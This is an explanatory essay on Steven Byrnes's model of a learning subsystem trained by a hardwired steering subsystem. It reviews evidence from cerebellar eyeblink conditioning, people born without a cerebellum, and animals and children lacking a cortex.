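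In the first trial, someone in the shed says "spider" just before a real one runs out, so the word and the shed gain equal weight. An uneventful visit with the dog barking then lowers the shed's weight. After the third trial the word has a weight of 0.875, and from then on it produces a flinch by itself, even in a quiet office with no spider. The fourth trial brings the weights of the shed and the dog close to zero.

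The example leaves out the hard part by treating "spider" as a ready-made input. In a real brain, the cortex must first form a concept that becomes active for the word, the sight of the animal and perhaps a book about it. The predictor's ability to generalise depends almost entirely on that concept. If the cortex hadn't linked the word to the sight, a person who had only seen spiders would not flinch at the word.

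The weights also need not start at zero. A reader of the fourth post suggested that the genome might set a few of them in advance, so that the predictor worked a little from birth and then improved. Byrnes replied that he had no strong objection in principle, but doubted that any part of the brain works this way. As a possible case, he cited a 2020 report by Li and colleagues that some output neurons of the fruit fly's mushroom body receive signals that seem to bypass its randomising stage. Such neurons might do better than chance from the start. He added that if the reader were right, "learning from scratch" would be false but little else in his model would change. This is fair, because even a cortex with a good deal of built-in content would have no innate neurons for debt, and the puzzle about learned wants would remain.

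### A switch between prediction and override

Wanting something takes more than flinching half a second early, so Byrnes adds a loop to get from short predictions to long ones. The predictor sends its output to a hardwired circuit, which returns one of two teaching signals. In what Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode", the circuit has no evidence of its own and sends the prediction back as though it had been correct. In "override mode", the circuit does have evidence and sends its own signal instead of the prediction.

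When someone in the office says "spider", the prediction is 0.875. If the flinch circuit defers to that prediction, the teaching signal is also 0.875, so the error is zero and the fear doesn't change. If the circuit overrides the prediction with 0 because nothing has touched the skin, the error is −0.875, and the word's weight drops to 0.4375, which is too low to cause another flinch. On this account, an unfounded fear can last as long as the hardwired circuits keep deferring to the prediction.

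Byrnes's main example is digestion. When a person holding a cracker expects to salivate, they do, because the brainstem follows the learned predictor's output unless something triggers an override. If food arrives and there are too few digestive enzymes, the brainstem overrides the predictor and triggers the release of more. If it has been triggering enzyme release for a long time and no food has come, it also overrides the predictor and stops the release. While the brainstem is following the predictor and the situation stays the same, the predictor learns nothing, since any steady guess counts as correct. When the situation changes, the new guess serves as the correct answer for the one just before it. Over time, the predictor comes to output whatever the next override is likely to be, even if that is many minutes away.

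Byrnes takes a real example from *Feeling Great*, a self-help book by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. His drama teacher told him to stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. Burns stood there in terror for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes suggests that Burns's brainstem finally overrode the alarm because nothing was happening and staying alarmed uses energy, and that this corrected the predictors in his amygdala. Ordinary theories of learning also predict that fear fades when no harm follows. Byrnes's explanation accounts better for the sudden ending, but that detail depends on Burns's memory of his schooldays.

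A well-known weakness of temporal-difference learning is that, in its simplest form, it moves value back only one time step per attempt. At 0.3 seconds a step, a person would need about ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that a single thought can last many time steps. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is already active on the bus to the restaurant and is still active at the first bite, so one lunch may be enough to connect the two.

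One of these long-range predictors forecasts valence, the signal of how good or bad the present thought is. The formula above adds the present reward to the value of what comes next, but in Byrnes's rule an override replaces the predicted value, so valence estimates only the next override, not the sum of all future rewards. He points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. He regards the difference between the rules as a detail, and says that summation could produce the same effect if the reward itself depended on the prediction. He has worked through the loop in his head but has not simulated it, so nobody yet knows whether it would learn stably with realistic numbers.

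Hardwired circuits can also override valence by combining several predictions. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats learned that a cue meant an unpleasantly salty taste. When the experimenters depleted the rats of salt, they immediately went for the cue they had been avoiding. If they had relied on a single learned value for the cue, they would have kept away. Byrnes supposes that a separate predictor signalled that salt was coming, and that the hypothalamus or brainstem, which monitors the body's salt, then assigned that prediction a positive value. Other theories can explain the result too, for instance by proposing that the animal works out from memory what the cue leads to.

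Dopamine responds quickly to bodily need. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of one of two foods and then measured dopamine while they chose between them. Dopamine release fell for the food they had just eaten. After they had filled up on ordinary food, it rose for sugar solution. The old pattern came back when the rats were hungry again. These results support the idea that the brain calculates reward from the state of the body as well as from past experience, although they don't show where it does so.

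### Why the teacher needs its own eyes

The scheme works only if the teaching signal comes from outside the circuit that is learning. If the flinch circuit relied on the visual cortex to detect approaching spiders, the cortex would at first send it noise, the circuit would flinch at random, and the predictor would learn to predict random flinches. So the steering subsystem needs its own senses, however crude, for teaching as well as for triggering escapes. For vision it has the superior colliculus, which can respond to threats directly, and for taste it has a nucleus in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks it receives smell signals through the necklace glomeruli, a small and little-known group of structures.

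Crude senses limit what the steering side can teach. If the innate detector fires at blown leaves as well as spiders, the predictor will learn to expect a flinch at leaves too. But a crude label can be enough to start training a much better detector. As Marblestone recounts, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012 that infants have an innate detector for one thing setting another in motion. The detector labels whatever caused the motion, usually a hand, and the infant learns to recognise hands from these labels. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the infant can then learn to tell where someone is looking. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman thus proposed teaching by crude innate labels before Byrnes did, though their model doesn't need anything like thought assessors.

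### From a good taste to a plan

Byrnes's example of a learned want is prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. He ate a slice two years earlier and wants another. When he took the first bite, taste signals went to both his cortex and his brainstem, and the brainstem reacted with saliva, hormones and a strong positive valence. His thought assessors had predicted a milder reaction, so the brainstem's signals corrected them. From then on, any thought that activated the concept "me eating prinsesstårta" came with a prediction of pleasure. He already believed before the first bite that the cake would be good, but he distinguishes that belief, held in the cortex, from the visceral expectation, which only the brainstem's corrections could produce.

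Planning comes from a cycle between the two subsystems. The cortex produces a thought, the assessors grade it on many scales at once, and the hardwired circuits use those grades to settle on a valence. A thought with high valence stays and can direct action, while one with low valence disappears and the cortex tries another. For example, a thought about cake can be an idle musing, a possible plan, or a firm decision to phone the bakery. Byrnes says that the assessors learn early in life that the firmer kinds of thought tend to come shortly before the imagined event happens. Each step towards a decision therefore feels slightly better than the last, and the person moves towards ordering the cake.

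This is the least precise part of the account, and Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of it. A reader pointed out that vividly imagining a mouthful of cake should activate the concept of eating it far more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map, although the map is more likely to lead to cake. The account therefore has to explain why people do more than daydream. Byrnes replied that people can tell workable plans from fantasies, so the cortex must contain some signal that separates them, and the assessors would learn to use it. He also rewrote the passage to avoid committing himself to what that signal is. The reply is plausible, but it explains much of planning by a feature of the cortex that nobody has identified.

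### The songbird's dopamine, and the fly's

Songbirds provide the closest biological case, because they practise by comparing their own attempts with a remembered song. In 2016 Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing male zebra finches while a computer played distorting sounds over some of the notes, so that the birds heard what sounded like their own mistakes. The neurons' activity dropped after a distorted note and rose when a note that the computer often distorted was left alone. This pattern closely matches the results of the juice experiments, although nobody gave the birds a reward.

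Marblestone adds in Asterisk that the feedback is sharp when a bird practises alone, but when he sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the learned song stays as it is. This is good evidence for one important step in Byrnes's model. A brain can generate a dopamine teaching signal by comparing behaviour with something it has learned, and it can turn the signal up or down to suit the occasion.

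Birdsong is weaker evidence for thought assessors themselves. Marblestone suggests that the bird first builds something like an assessor for "this matches my tutor's song" and then uses it to train its singing. But Byrnes defines an assessor as a circuit that learns to predict a hardwired reaction, and it isn't clear what hardwired reaction a well-matched note would cause. The birds may have a special-purpose comparison circuit that evolved for song, with no equivalent for debt or embarrassment.

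Fruit flies have about twenty types of dopamine neuron, and each type sends signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body. This is evidence against a single reward signal, which would not need so many separate pathways. Byrnes expects humans to have far more predictors, from dozens to thousands, mainly in the striatum, broadly defined to include part of the amygdala. Most of that tissue would handle valence, and small patches would each predict one bodily reaction, such as goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Evolution would fix which reaction a patch controls, but what triggers it would depend on the person's experience.

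Some anatomical evidence supports this. Lischinsky and colleagues found in 2023 that two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins respond in different situations and connect to different targets. In 2020, Verharen and colleagues described dopamine neurons that fire when something unpleasant happens, and four of the five areas they reach are places where Byrnes expects to find predictors of bodily reactions. In 2024 he dropped another piece of evidence after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that it had a different explanation. He says he has no very solid evidence either way. Marblestone supports the theory but told Patel that it is very speculative and that it's hard to say what the next experiment should be. The most important missing evidence is a recording of one cell group learning to predict one hardwired reaction from an abstract idea, which nobody has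 made yet.

### Learning without reward

Many neuroscientists think the cortex learns mainly from its own mistaken predictions about what it will see, hear and feel next. The correct answer arrives a moment later, so this learning needs no reward or hardwired teacher. In O'Reilly's proposal about the thalamus, the same cells represent first the prediction and then the outcome. As evidence, O'Reilly cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026), who stimulated connected neurons in a laboratory preparation for a fifth of a second at a time, setting the rate separately for each half. After ten repetitions, a rise from 25 to 50 pulses per second had strengthened the connection, and a fall from 50 to 25 had weakened it. A constant rate had no net effect, even at 50 pulses per second, when the cells were most active.

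That last result is hard to reconcile with the older idea that connections simply strengthen when two cells are very active together. It fits O'Reilly's claim that synapses respond to the change between a prediction and its outcome, but it shows only that a synapse can register such a change. The experiment doesn't test whether a living cortex uses the first half of the cycle for predictions, and other researchers think separate groups of neurons carry the errors.

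Byrnes accepts that predictive learning provides most of the cortex's knowledge, but he denies that it can determine what an animal should do. If someone predicts that they will sing and then sings, the prediction was correct, but predicting a dance and then dancing would have been just as correct. Something else has to make one action better than the other, and Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem does this. O'Reilly's theory and the thought assessors are therefore compatible in principle, although they differ in emphasis. O'Reilly relies on one general learning method throughout the cortex, while Marblestone suspects that evolution supplied many specific teaching signals for different areas at different ages.

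Some of the difference may disappear if, as Marblestone suggested to Patel, the cortex can predict any of its inputs, including the body's own reactions, from any of the others. Some areas would predict sounds from sights, and others would predict whether a muscle is about to tense or the heart is about to speed up. The brain would then need no special machinery to predict a flinch, and Byrnes's distinctive claim would be about what happens when the prediction reaches a hardwired circuit, which can either act on it or overrule it.

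## Does the cerebellum learn from error signals sent by the brainstem?

In the laboratory, a rabbit or mouse can learn to blink at a tone that is always followed by a puff of air to the eye, much as the golfer learns to flinch at a shout. This learning depends on the cerebellum. According to a theory from around 1970, the teaching signal comes from the inferior olive, a small nucleus in the lower brainstem. Physiologists developed and tested this theory without reference to Byrnes's two subsystems, so their results are independent evidence about his model.

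### The circuit

Signals enter the cerebellum along two kinds of fibre. One kind, the mossy fibres, carries information about sights, sounds, posture and intended movements from the spinal cord, the brainstem and, through a relay, the cortex. Mossy fibres end on granule cells, tiny neurons that make up most of the more than 50 billion neurons in the cerebellum. Each granule cell combines signals from a few mossy fibres, in a mixture that many theorists treat as nearly random. Its output travels along a long, thin parallel fibre that crosses the branches of many Purkinje cells.

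A Purkinje cell receives input from well over 100,000 parallel fibres. Purkinje cell axons are the only output of the cerebellar cortex, and they inhibit the cells they reach. Most of these cells are in the cerebellar nuclei, small clusters of neurons deep inside the cerebellum that send its output to the rest of the brain.

Climbing fibres come only from the inferior olive. Each adult Purkinje cell receives just one, which winds around its branches and makes hundreds of contacts with them. Parallel fibres drive the cell's ordinary "simple" spikes, dozens a second. The climbing fibre fires about once a second, each time setting off a "complex" spike, a large discharge that floods the cell's branches with calcium. The climbing fibre fires too rarely to steer a movement from moment to moment, which suggested to theorists that it might be there for learning.

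### The theory of Marr, Albus and Ito

David Marr proposed in 1969 that the climbing fibre trains the Purkinje cell by changing its connections with parallel fibres. James Albus published a similar theory in 1971, and Masao Ito applied the idea to the control of movement. Marr expected the connections to grow stronger, while Albus argued that they should weaken. In 1982 Ito and Masanobu Kano stimulated parallel fibres and climbing fibres together and found a lasting weakening of the parallel-fibre connections, as Albus had predicted. Neuroscientists call this long-term depression, or LTD.

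A simplified modern version of the learning rule is:

Δwᵢ = −α xᵢ (c − c₀)

Here wᵢ is the strength of the connection from parallel fibre i. The term xᵢ is 1 if that fibre was active within about the last 100 milliseconds and 0 otherwise. The term c is 1 if the climbing fibre fires and 0 otherwise, c₀ is the climbing fibre's usual chance of firing in a window of that length, and α sets the speed of learning. A connection therefore weakens if its parallel fibre was active just before a climbing-fibre spike, and strengthens a little if its parallel fibre was active while the climbing fibre stayed quiet.

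This is learning by example. Dopamine neurons spread their signal over wide areas, but each Purkinje cell receives a single climbing fibre, which can signal a particular error at a particular moment. This works only if the wiring matches, so that a climbing fibre that responds to trouble at the right eye reaches Purkinje cells whose output moves the right eyelid. Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch allows the genome to specify this match, because it is large-scale wiring and not learned content.

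An early test used a task in which the subject had to hold the wrist steady against a load. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* describes how complex spikes became more frequent while the subject adapted to a new load, then returned to their baseline rate once the subject had learned the task. An error signal should behave this way, but this correlation can't show that the spikes caused the learning.

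### A blink that comes before the puff

Eyeblink conditioning is the standard way to study this circuit. The experimenter plays a tone and, about 250 milliseconds later, blows a puff of air at the eye. At first the animal blinks only at the puff, but after many pairings it blinks at the tone. *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* explains that the eyelid closes just before the puff is due, and that a longer interval in training produces a later blink.

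In the theory, mossy fibres signal the tone and climbing fibres signal the puff. Suppose the tone activates five groups of granule cells in turn, each for 50 milliseconds, so the fourth group fires from 150 to 200 milliseconds after the tone begins and the fifth from 200 to 250. It is still unclear how the cerebellum might produce such a sequence from a steady tone. Let every connection start with a strength of 1, and let α be 0.1. Since the climbing fibre fires about once a second, c₀ for a 100-millisecond window is also 0.1.

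The puff at 250 milliseconds makes the climbing fibre fire. The fourth and fifth groups were active in the preceding 100 milliseconds, so each pairing weakens their connections by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and after five pairings their strength has fallen from 1 to 0.55. The connections from the first three groups stay at 1 on average, because the climbing fibre fires only at its usual rate during their windows.

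The Purkinje cell now fires much less from 150 milliseconds after the tone starts. Its firing normally inhibits the cerebellar nuclei, so the drop lets them fire more, and their output reaches the eyelid muscle through the brainstem. The eyelid starts to close before the puff arrives because the connections that weaken are those that were active shortly before the error.

The learning also has to stop. Some cells in the cerebellar nuclei inhibit the olive, so as the learned blink grows, the puff becomes less likely to make the climbing fibre fire. In the invented example, the average change for the fourth and fifth groups would be:

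| Situation | Chance of a climbing-fibre spike | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Early training: the puff is unexpected | 1 | −0.09 |
| Late training: the puff is expected | 0.1 | 0 |
| After training: the tone comes without a puff | 0 | +0.01 |

When the experimenter stops the puffs, the inhibited olive falls silent after the tone, the connections recover, and the learned blink fades. Experiments in animals have found something like this. Medina, Nores and Mauk reported in 2002 that inhibition of climbing fibres is the signal for this fading, and Kim, Ohmae and Medina found in 2020 that the inhibitory signal from the cerebellum to the olive is enough to cause it.

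Lesions confirm that the learning happens in the cerebellum. According to *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents*, animals that have lost the whole telencephalon can still learn to blink at a signal, but removing the cerebellum eliminates the learned blink. Even a small lesion in one of the cerebellar nuclei eliminates it permanently. The reflex blink at the puff doesn't need the cerebellum.

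### Steadying the gaze

When a person's head turns, their eyes turn the other way at the same speed, which keeps the image on the retina still. The basic circuit for this vestibulo-ocular reflex lies in the brainstem and takes its input from the balance organs of the inner ear. The cerebellum adjusts how strongly the reflex responds.

The vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes to offset head movements, has to adjust when someone wears spectacles that double the size of everything. If the head turns at 10 degrees a second, the eyes must now turn at 20 to keep the image still. At first they turn at 10, so the image slides across the retina at the remaining 10 degrees a second. Climbing fibres signal this slip, and the reflex grows stronger with practice. The brain doesn't have to interpret the error, because an image that slides during a head turn means the reflex is badly set.

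Kimpo, Rinaldi and colleagues (2014), in *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning*, compared training that strengthens the reflex with training that weakens it. Their trial-by-trial analysis suggested that climbing-fibre signals contributed to learned increases in the reflex but not to learned decreases. They then used light to activate climbing fibres in mice while turning the animals without visual feedback. This artificial error signal could strengthen the reflex but did not weaken it.

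In 2009 Ke, Guo and Raymond trained monkeys in a way that produced no teaching signal in the climbing fibres, and the reflex still adapted. They suggested that the Purkinje cells' simple spikes, which change whenever the eyes make a corrective movement, can also act as a teaching signal. Plasticity in the cells that Purkinje cells inhibit could then store what the animal learned.

### Switching the climbing fibres on and off

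The two explanations are hard to separate because an error, the reflex that corrects it and the change in simple spikes all happen at about the same time. Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, separated them for the eyeblink. Their mice walked on a treadmill, with a white light as the warning signal. In a normal session, a puff followed the light by 300 milliseconds in 90 trials, and the light appeared alone in ten.

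In one experiment, they replaced the air puff with a laser. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into cells of the inferior olive, so that the laser made climbing fibres fire. The laser caused little or no blink by itself, yet over several days the mice learned to blink at the warning light about as well as mice trained with real puffs. When the interval between the warning light and the laser grew to 500 milliseconds, the learned blinks came later. An animal can learn a protective movement from climbing-fibre spikes, even if nothing touches its eye and it makes little or no reflex blink during training.

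The opposite experiment used a protein that silences cells under light. Four mice received real puffs while a laser silenced their climbing fibres. They still blinked at every puff but learned nothing. Four control mice with the same protein but no laser learned normally.

The strongest evidence came from an unintended effect of the light-sensitive protein, which interfered with the climbing fibres even when the laser was off. The mice that had learned so well from the laser could not learn from ordinary puffs. Their spontaneous complex spikes were only slightly rarer, but a puff was much less likely to evoke one. When the researchers injected a fivefold weaker dose of the virus, complex spikes and learning both returned to normal.

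Silva and colleagues also tested the rival signals. Stimulating Purkinje cells directly produced learning, which would fit the simple-spike theory, but the timing of the learned blinks depended on when the laser pulse started, not on whether simple spikes had increased or decreased or when the forced blink had occurred. They concluded that the laser probably set off calcium signals like those of a complex spike. Stimulating granule cells changed the simple spikes and caused a blink without any sign of a complex spike, and six mice trained that way learned nothing.

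The groups were small, mostly four to seven mice, and the researchers knew which mice had received which treatment. But the effects were large, and several manipulations gave consistent results. There is now very good evidence that climbing fibres are both necessary and sufficient for eyeblink conditioning. This does not refute the monkey result, which concerned a different kind of learning, and Silva and colleagues leave open the possibility that large volleys of parallel-fibre activity alone can drive learning during whole-body movement.

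### Mice that learn without the usual weakening

Even if climbing fibres supply the teaching signal, the theory could still be wrong about which change they cause. In 2011 Schonewille and colleagues tested three kinds of mutant mice whose parallel-fibre connections did not show LTD. According to *Contribution of Cerebellar Sensorimotor Adaptation to Hippocampal Spatial Memory*, the mice showed no impairment in motor learning on many tasks that depend on the cerebellum. The researchers suggested that strengthening these connections may matter more than weakening them, but they did not rule out that some other form of plasticity had taken over.

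One reply from defenders of LTD is that the mutants did not lack it completely. According to *Physiology of Cerebellar Reserve*, researchers later produced LTD in the same mutants by stimulating the fibres differently. The review also describes a tool that blocks LTD only while a light is on, by stopping synapses from withdrawing their receptors. This gives the brain no time to compensate for the defect as it develops, and mice treated this way were worse at adapting the gaze reflex.

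Studies of other mutant mice also link LTD to motor learning. *Enhancement of Both Long-Term Depression Induction and Optokinetic Response Adaptation in Mice* reports that mice lacking the protein delphilin showed LTD more readily than normal and adapted better in a related eye-movement task. Mice with mutations in the receptor GluRδ2 were poor at both LTD and motor learning. The GluRδ2 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Purkinje cells in these mice also have several climbing fibres and lack some parallel-fibre contacts, and either defect might impair learning.

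Inoshita and Hirano (2018), in *Occurrence of long-term depression in the cerebellar flocculus during adaptation*, looked more directly for LTD in normal mice as they learned, and found it. This shows that LTD accompanies the learning, but not that the learning depends on it.

Learning also occurs outside Purkinje cells. *Synaptic mechanisms for associative learning in the cerebellar nuclei* reports that mice learned well-timed blinks when the warning signal was laser stimulation of mossy-fibre endings in the cerebellar nuclei. The cerebellum therefore probably stores what it learns in several places and by several mechanisms, including LTD. This is compatible with Byrnes's model, which doesn't specify which synapses change or in which direction.

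### Is the olive's signal hardwired?

The teaching signal for the air puff appears to be hardwired. Touch signals from the eye reach the inferior olive through the brainstem, and since animals without a telencephalon can still learn the blink, neither the cortex nor the striatum is needed to produce the signal. The puff triggers both the reflex blink and the teaching signal, as Byrnes's account of the flinch requires.

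However, the cerebellum inhibits the inferior olive, so the olive's response to the air puff depends on what the cerebellum has already learned. Ohmae and Medina reported in 2015 that climbing fibres in mice carry a temporal-difference prediction error during eyeblink learning. The fibres responded strongly to an unexpected puff and weakly to an expected one. They also came to respond to the warning signal itself, which the simple rule above does not explain. The same formula describes dopamine neurons, with juice in place of the puff. In both cases, the response to the raw event is innate and the expectation that modifies it is learned.

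Other climbing-fibre signals have less to do with innate reactions. In 2005, Carey, Medina and Lisberger studied monkeys learning to follow a moving target with their eyes. They showed that stimulating MT, an area of visual cortex that responds to motion, could substitute for the sight of the target changing direction as a teaching signal. MT belongs to the learning subsystem in Byrnes's division, so here one learning circuit helps to train another. In 2018, Heffley and colleagues found that in mice trained to release a lever for a reward, climbing fibres responded more to correctly timed releases than to mistakes, the opposite of what an error signal for movement should do. The fibres' activity tracked whether a reward was likely.

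Julie Fiez and Catherine Stoodley, who study the cerebellum's part in language, go further and propose in *Small but Mighty* (2024) that the cerebellum serves as a "learning machine" for the cerebral cortex. In movement, one part of the cerebellum may learn to predict what a command will do, and another may learn which command will achieve a desired result. Fiez and Stoodley suggest that the same arrangement could speed up speech and thought, with the cortex's own results supplying the correction. This remains a proposal, but the outer parts of the human cerebellum connect with areas of cortex that serve language and planning, and expanded along with them.

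The cerebellum is good evidence that an outside signal can train a large circuit to anticipate events, but weaker evidence that this signal comes from the steering subsystem. The signal does come from there for protective reflexes, with some learned adjustment, but for much of the human cerebellum the inferior olive may mostly relay signals that began in the cortex.

The experiments also leave open whether the cerebellum learns from scratch in Byrnes's strict sense. Experimenters pair a tone with a puff of air because animals have no inborn tendency to blink at tones. The task can show that the circuit learns something new, but not whether its connections held anything useful before training.

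### People born without a cerebellum

If the cerebellum is a learning circuit that refines what other structures can already do crudely, a person without one should be slow and clumsy but not helpless. Researchers can roughly check this prediction in a few people with cerebellar agenesis, in which the cerebellum fails to develop.

The best-known case of cerebellar agenesis is H.C., who died in London in 1939 at the age of 76. Anatomists found only a small nodule where his cerebellum should have been. His case gave rise to a story that a person could move normally without a cerebellum, which the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed in 1994 as a medical myth. Boyd (2010), in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, responded with H.C.'s hospital notes and death certificate, which were among Boyd's father's papers. The certificate gives H.C.'s occupation as manual labourer, which shows that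 he could hold a job. The notes cover only his last nine years, when he was ill and had slow, slurred speech, so they don't show how well he moved while he was working.

*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a living patient, a 24-year-old woman in China whose scans showed no cerebellar tissue. She first stood without help at four and walked at seven, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. She never ran or jumped. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her words and had a mild intellectual disability, but she understood language well, and she was married with a daughter.

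*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes two more people born without a cerebellum, a 55-year-old accountant and a 70-year-old retired mechanic. Doctors had diagnosed the accountant with cerebral palsy when she was two, and nobody scanned her brain until she complained of back pain. She had fallen throughout her life and had broken bones as a result. The mechanic had always had trouble with balance and very slurred speech.

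Fiez and Stoodley call it a "neuromyth" that people born with little or no cerebellum are unaffected, since every well-studied case has involved both motor and cognitive problems. Severity varies widely. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* describes a 48-year-old man whose severe early delays in movement, thinking and emotion improved over the years. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) describes a girl whose abilities declined between the ages of five and fifteen, but she also had a malformed cortex and, like most such patients, some remaining cerebellar tissue. Many affected children die young, and doctors often find the mildest adult cases by accident, so the published cases are a poor guide to what is typical.

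These cases fit the idea that the cerebellum improves skills that other parts of the brain can manage slowly and roughly without it, but they fit other accounts equally well, since almost any theory would predict clumsiness. A blink test is more specific, because the theory of Marr, Albus and Ito predicts that a person with no Purkinje cells should never learn to blink before the puff. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) reports such a test in a woman of 26, apparently the patient whom Yu and colleagues had described. She did not learn to do this and was also poor at judging time.

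## What can newborns, and animals without a cortex, already do?

In Byrnes's model, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are useless until they have learned something, so the hypothalamus and brainstem must produce any useful behaviour that a newborn has not learned. Evidence that newborns are capable does not by itself refute this, because they may have learned in the womb or be relying on the brainstem. Byrnes adds that some reported behaviours may not be real, and that a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

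Most experiments look for behaviour that survives without a cortex, not for unlearned behaviour that the cortex produces. Behaviour that survives fits the model, but it would also fit a brain whose cortex had useful innate circuits, as long as the brainstem could produce the behaviour without them.

### Rats and cats without a cortex

After rats recover from surgery to remove their cortex, they can climb, hang from bars, groom, swim, eat and defend themselves, according to Merker's (2007) review *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, which relies mainly on experiments by Ian Whishaw. A casual observer would notice nothing wrong with them in an ordinary cage, though an expert could pick them out by their posture and movements. Both sexes can mate with a normal partner, but they leave out some of the usual movements and perform others abnormally. Females that lost their cortex as newborns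 are imperfect mothers, but they raise pups to maturity.

Much of this also holds for cats that lose their cortex in infancy. They move about purposefully, find their way by sight and touch, and can learn to use visual cues to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze. Cats without a cortex are also known for outbursts of rage, which suggest that the cortex normally restrains some innate drives.

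Some of the best measurements of what animals can do without a cortex come from rough-and-tumble play. When young rats wrestle, one often pins the other, holding it on its back. For *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex of newborn rats and watched them play as juveniles. Pairs without a cortex pinned each other about half as often as normal pairs, and for shorter periods. But their play looked essentially normal, and they played just as vigorously and invited each other to play as often. When the researchers paired these rats with intact ones, the difference in the number of pins disappeared.

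A poorer sense of touch may explain part of the drop in pinning. Removing only the parietal cortex, which handles touch, reduced pinning by 65%, while removing the frontal cortex did not reduce it. In *Sensory modulation of juvenile play in rats*, Siviy and Panksepp numbed the backs of intact young rats and found that pinning fell by 35% to 70%, though the rats still tried to start games about as often. Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010) conclude in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain* that structures below the cortex produce the urge to play and the behaviour itself, and that the cortex adjusts play to the animal's age and situation.

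The urge to play seems to need little learning. In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp housed some rats alone from the age of 15 days and others with their mother or littermates. In tests after day 24, the isolated rats played as often as the others. They therefore didn't need to practice with playmates after day 15, though they could have learned something in their first two weeks.

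The usual objection to early surgery is that a young brain can reorganise, so other tissue may have taken over the cortex's normal work. Merker reports that animals that lose their cortex as adults, when the brain is less able to reorganise, still explore, feed and defend themselves. However, an adult's cortex may have spent months training other structures before the surgeon removed it. Because each kind of experiment makes up for the other's weakness, together they provide strong evidence that rats do not need a cortex for their basic instincts.

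However, these rats still have a striatum and a cerebellum, which Byrnes also includes in the learning subsystem. Merker notes that some of the surviving behaviour depends on the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The basal ganglia might also explain how rats without a cortex do as well as intact rats on several learning tests. The experiments therefore test the prediction only for the cortex, not for the whole learning subsystem.

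There is more direct evidence that the remaining behaviour comes from the steering subsystem. Merker cites many experiments in which researchers stimulated the brain with electrodes. Stimulating the midbrain, or the part that contains the hypothalamus, tended to produce complete, natural-looking actions such as exploring, feeding or attacking. Stimulating higher or lower sites tended to produce fragments of behaviour.

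### Children born with almost no cortex

In a rare condition called hydranencephaly, a stroke or other damage destroys most of a fetus's cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that the children Merker studied were missing roughly 80% of their brains. Some cortex usually survives, often at the back or along the midline, but it may not work or may have lost its connections.

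Newborns with hydranencephaly, who lack most of their cortex, may have no obvious symptoms. Doctors sometimes miss the condition until the baby fails to reach the usual milestones several months later. This is good evidence for Byrnes's prediction, but it covers only what parents and doctors notice. A routine examination mostly checks reflexes and could easily miss a subtle contribution from the cortex.

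The children's difficulties become severe during the first year. They develop stiff or weak muscles and cerebral palsy, and often have seizures. Many die young, but with good care some live for decades. Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne assessed four such children in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999) and judged all four to be conscious. Merker wanted more evidence, so he joined an internet group for their families and read more than 26,000 messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the children, aged ten months to five years, and their families, and recorded four hours of video.

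Merker saw them turn towards sounds, smile, laugh, cry and respond differently to familiar people. They preferred particular toys and tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys.

Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, then surveyed 108 caregivers of children with the condition. Around 90 people answered each question:

| What caregivers reported about the child | Yes |
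|---|---|
| Can hear | 93% |
| Cries | 91% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| Recognises certain voices | 88% |
| Anticipates events, such as a particular television programme | 37% |
| Understands any specific words | 34% |
| Can see (a further 39% answered "sometimes") | 31% |
| Reaches for objects | 26% |
| Uses any words meaningfully | 14% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part of the body that hurt | 9% |

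The caregivers were volunteers from a support group, and nobody examined the children to check their answers. Twenty-nine of the children had already died. Aleman and Merker argue that the parents did not exaggerate much, since 91% said they had never seen their child touch a part of the body that hurt, although almost all believed that the child felt pain. This supports the parents' reports of visible actions, but they could still be generous when judging whether a smile means recognition.

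Merker doubts that the surviving cortex explains any of what the children can do, because the tissue that survives often belongs to the visual cortex and almost never to the auditory cortex, yet the children hear better than they see. The brainstem's hearing circuits are intact, while the damage often affects the optic nerve. This is a good argument about hearing, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from surviving cortex to other abilities. Merker also cites the neurologist Eduard Gamper, who in 1926 described a girl with a thalamus that did not work and no brain tissue above it. She smiled normally, so the cortex cannot be necessary for smiling.

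Byrnes's model can easily explain the smiling and crying, but the recognition of voices and television programmes is harder to explain. If the caregivers are right, some part of the brain has stored memories of particular people and routines, but nobody has established which part. It could be the surviving cortex, the striatum or the cerebellum. If it is the brainstem, then the brainstem must be capable of richer learning than Byrnes allows, since he limits it to a few adjustable quantities.

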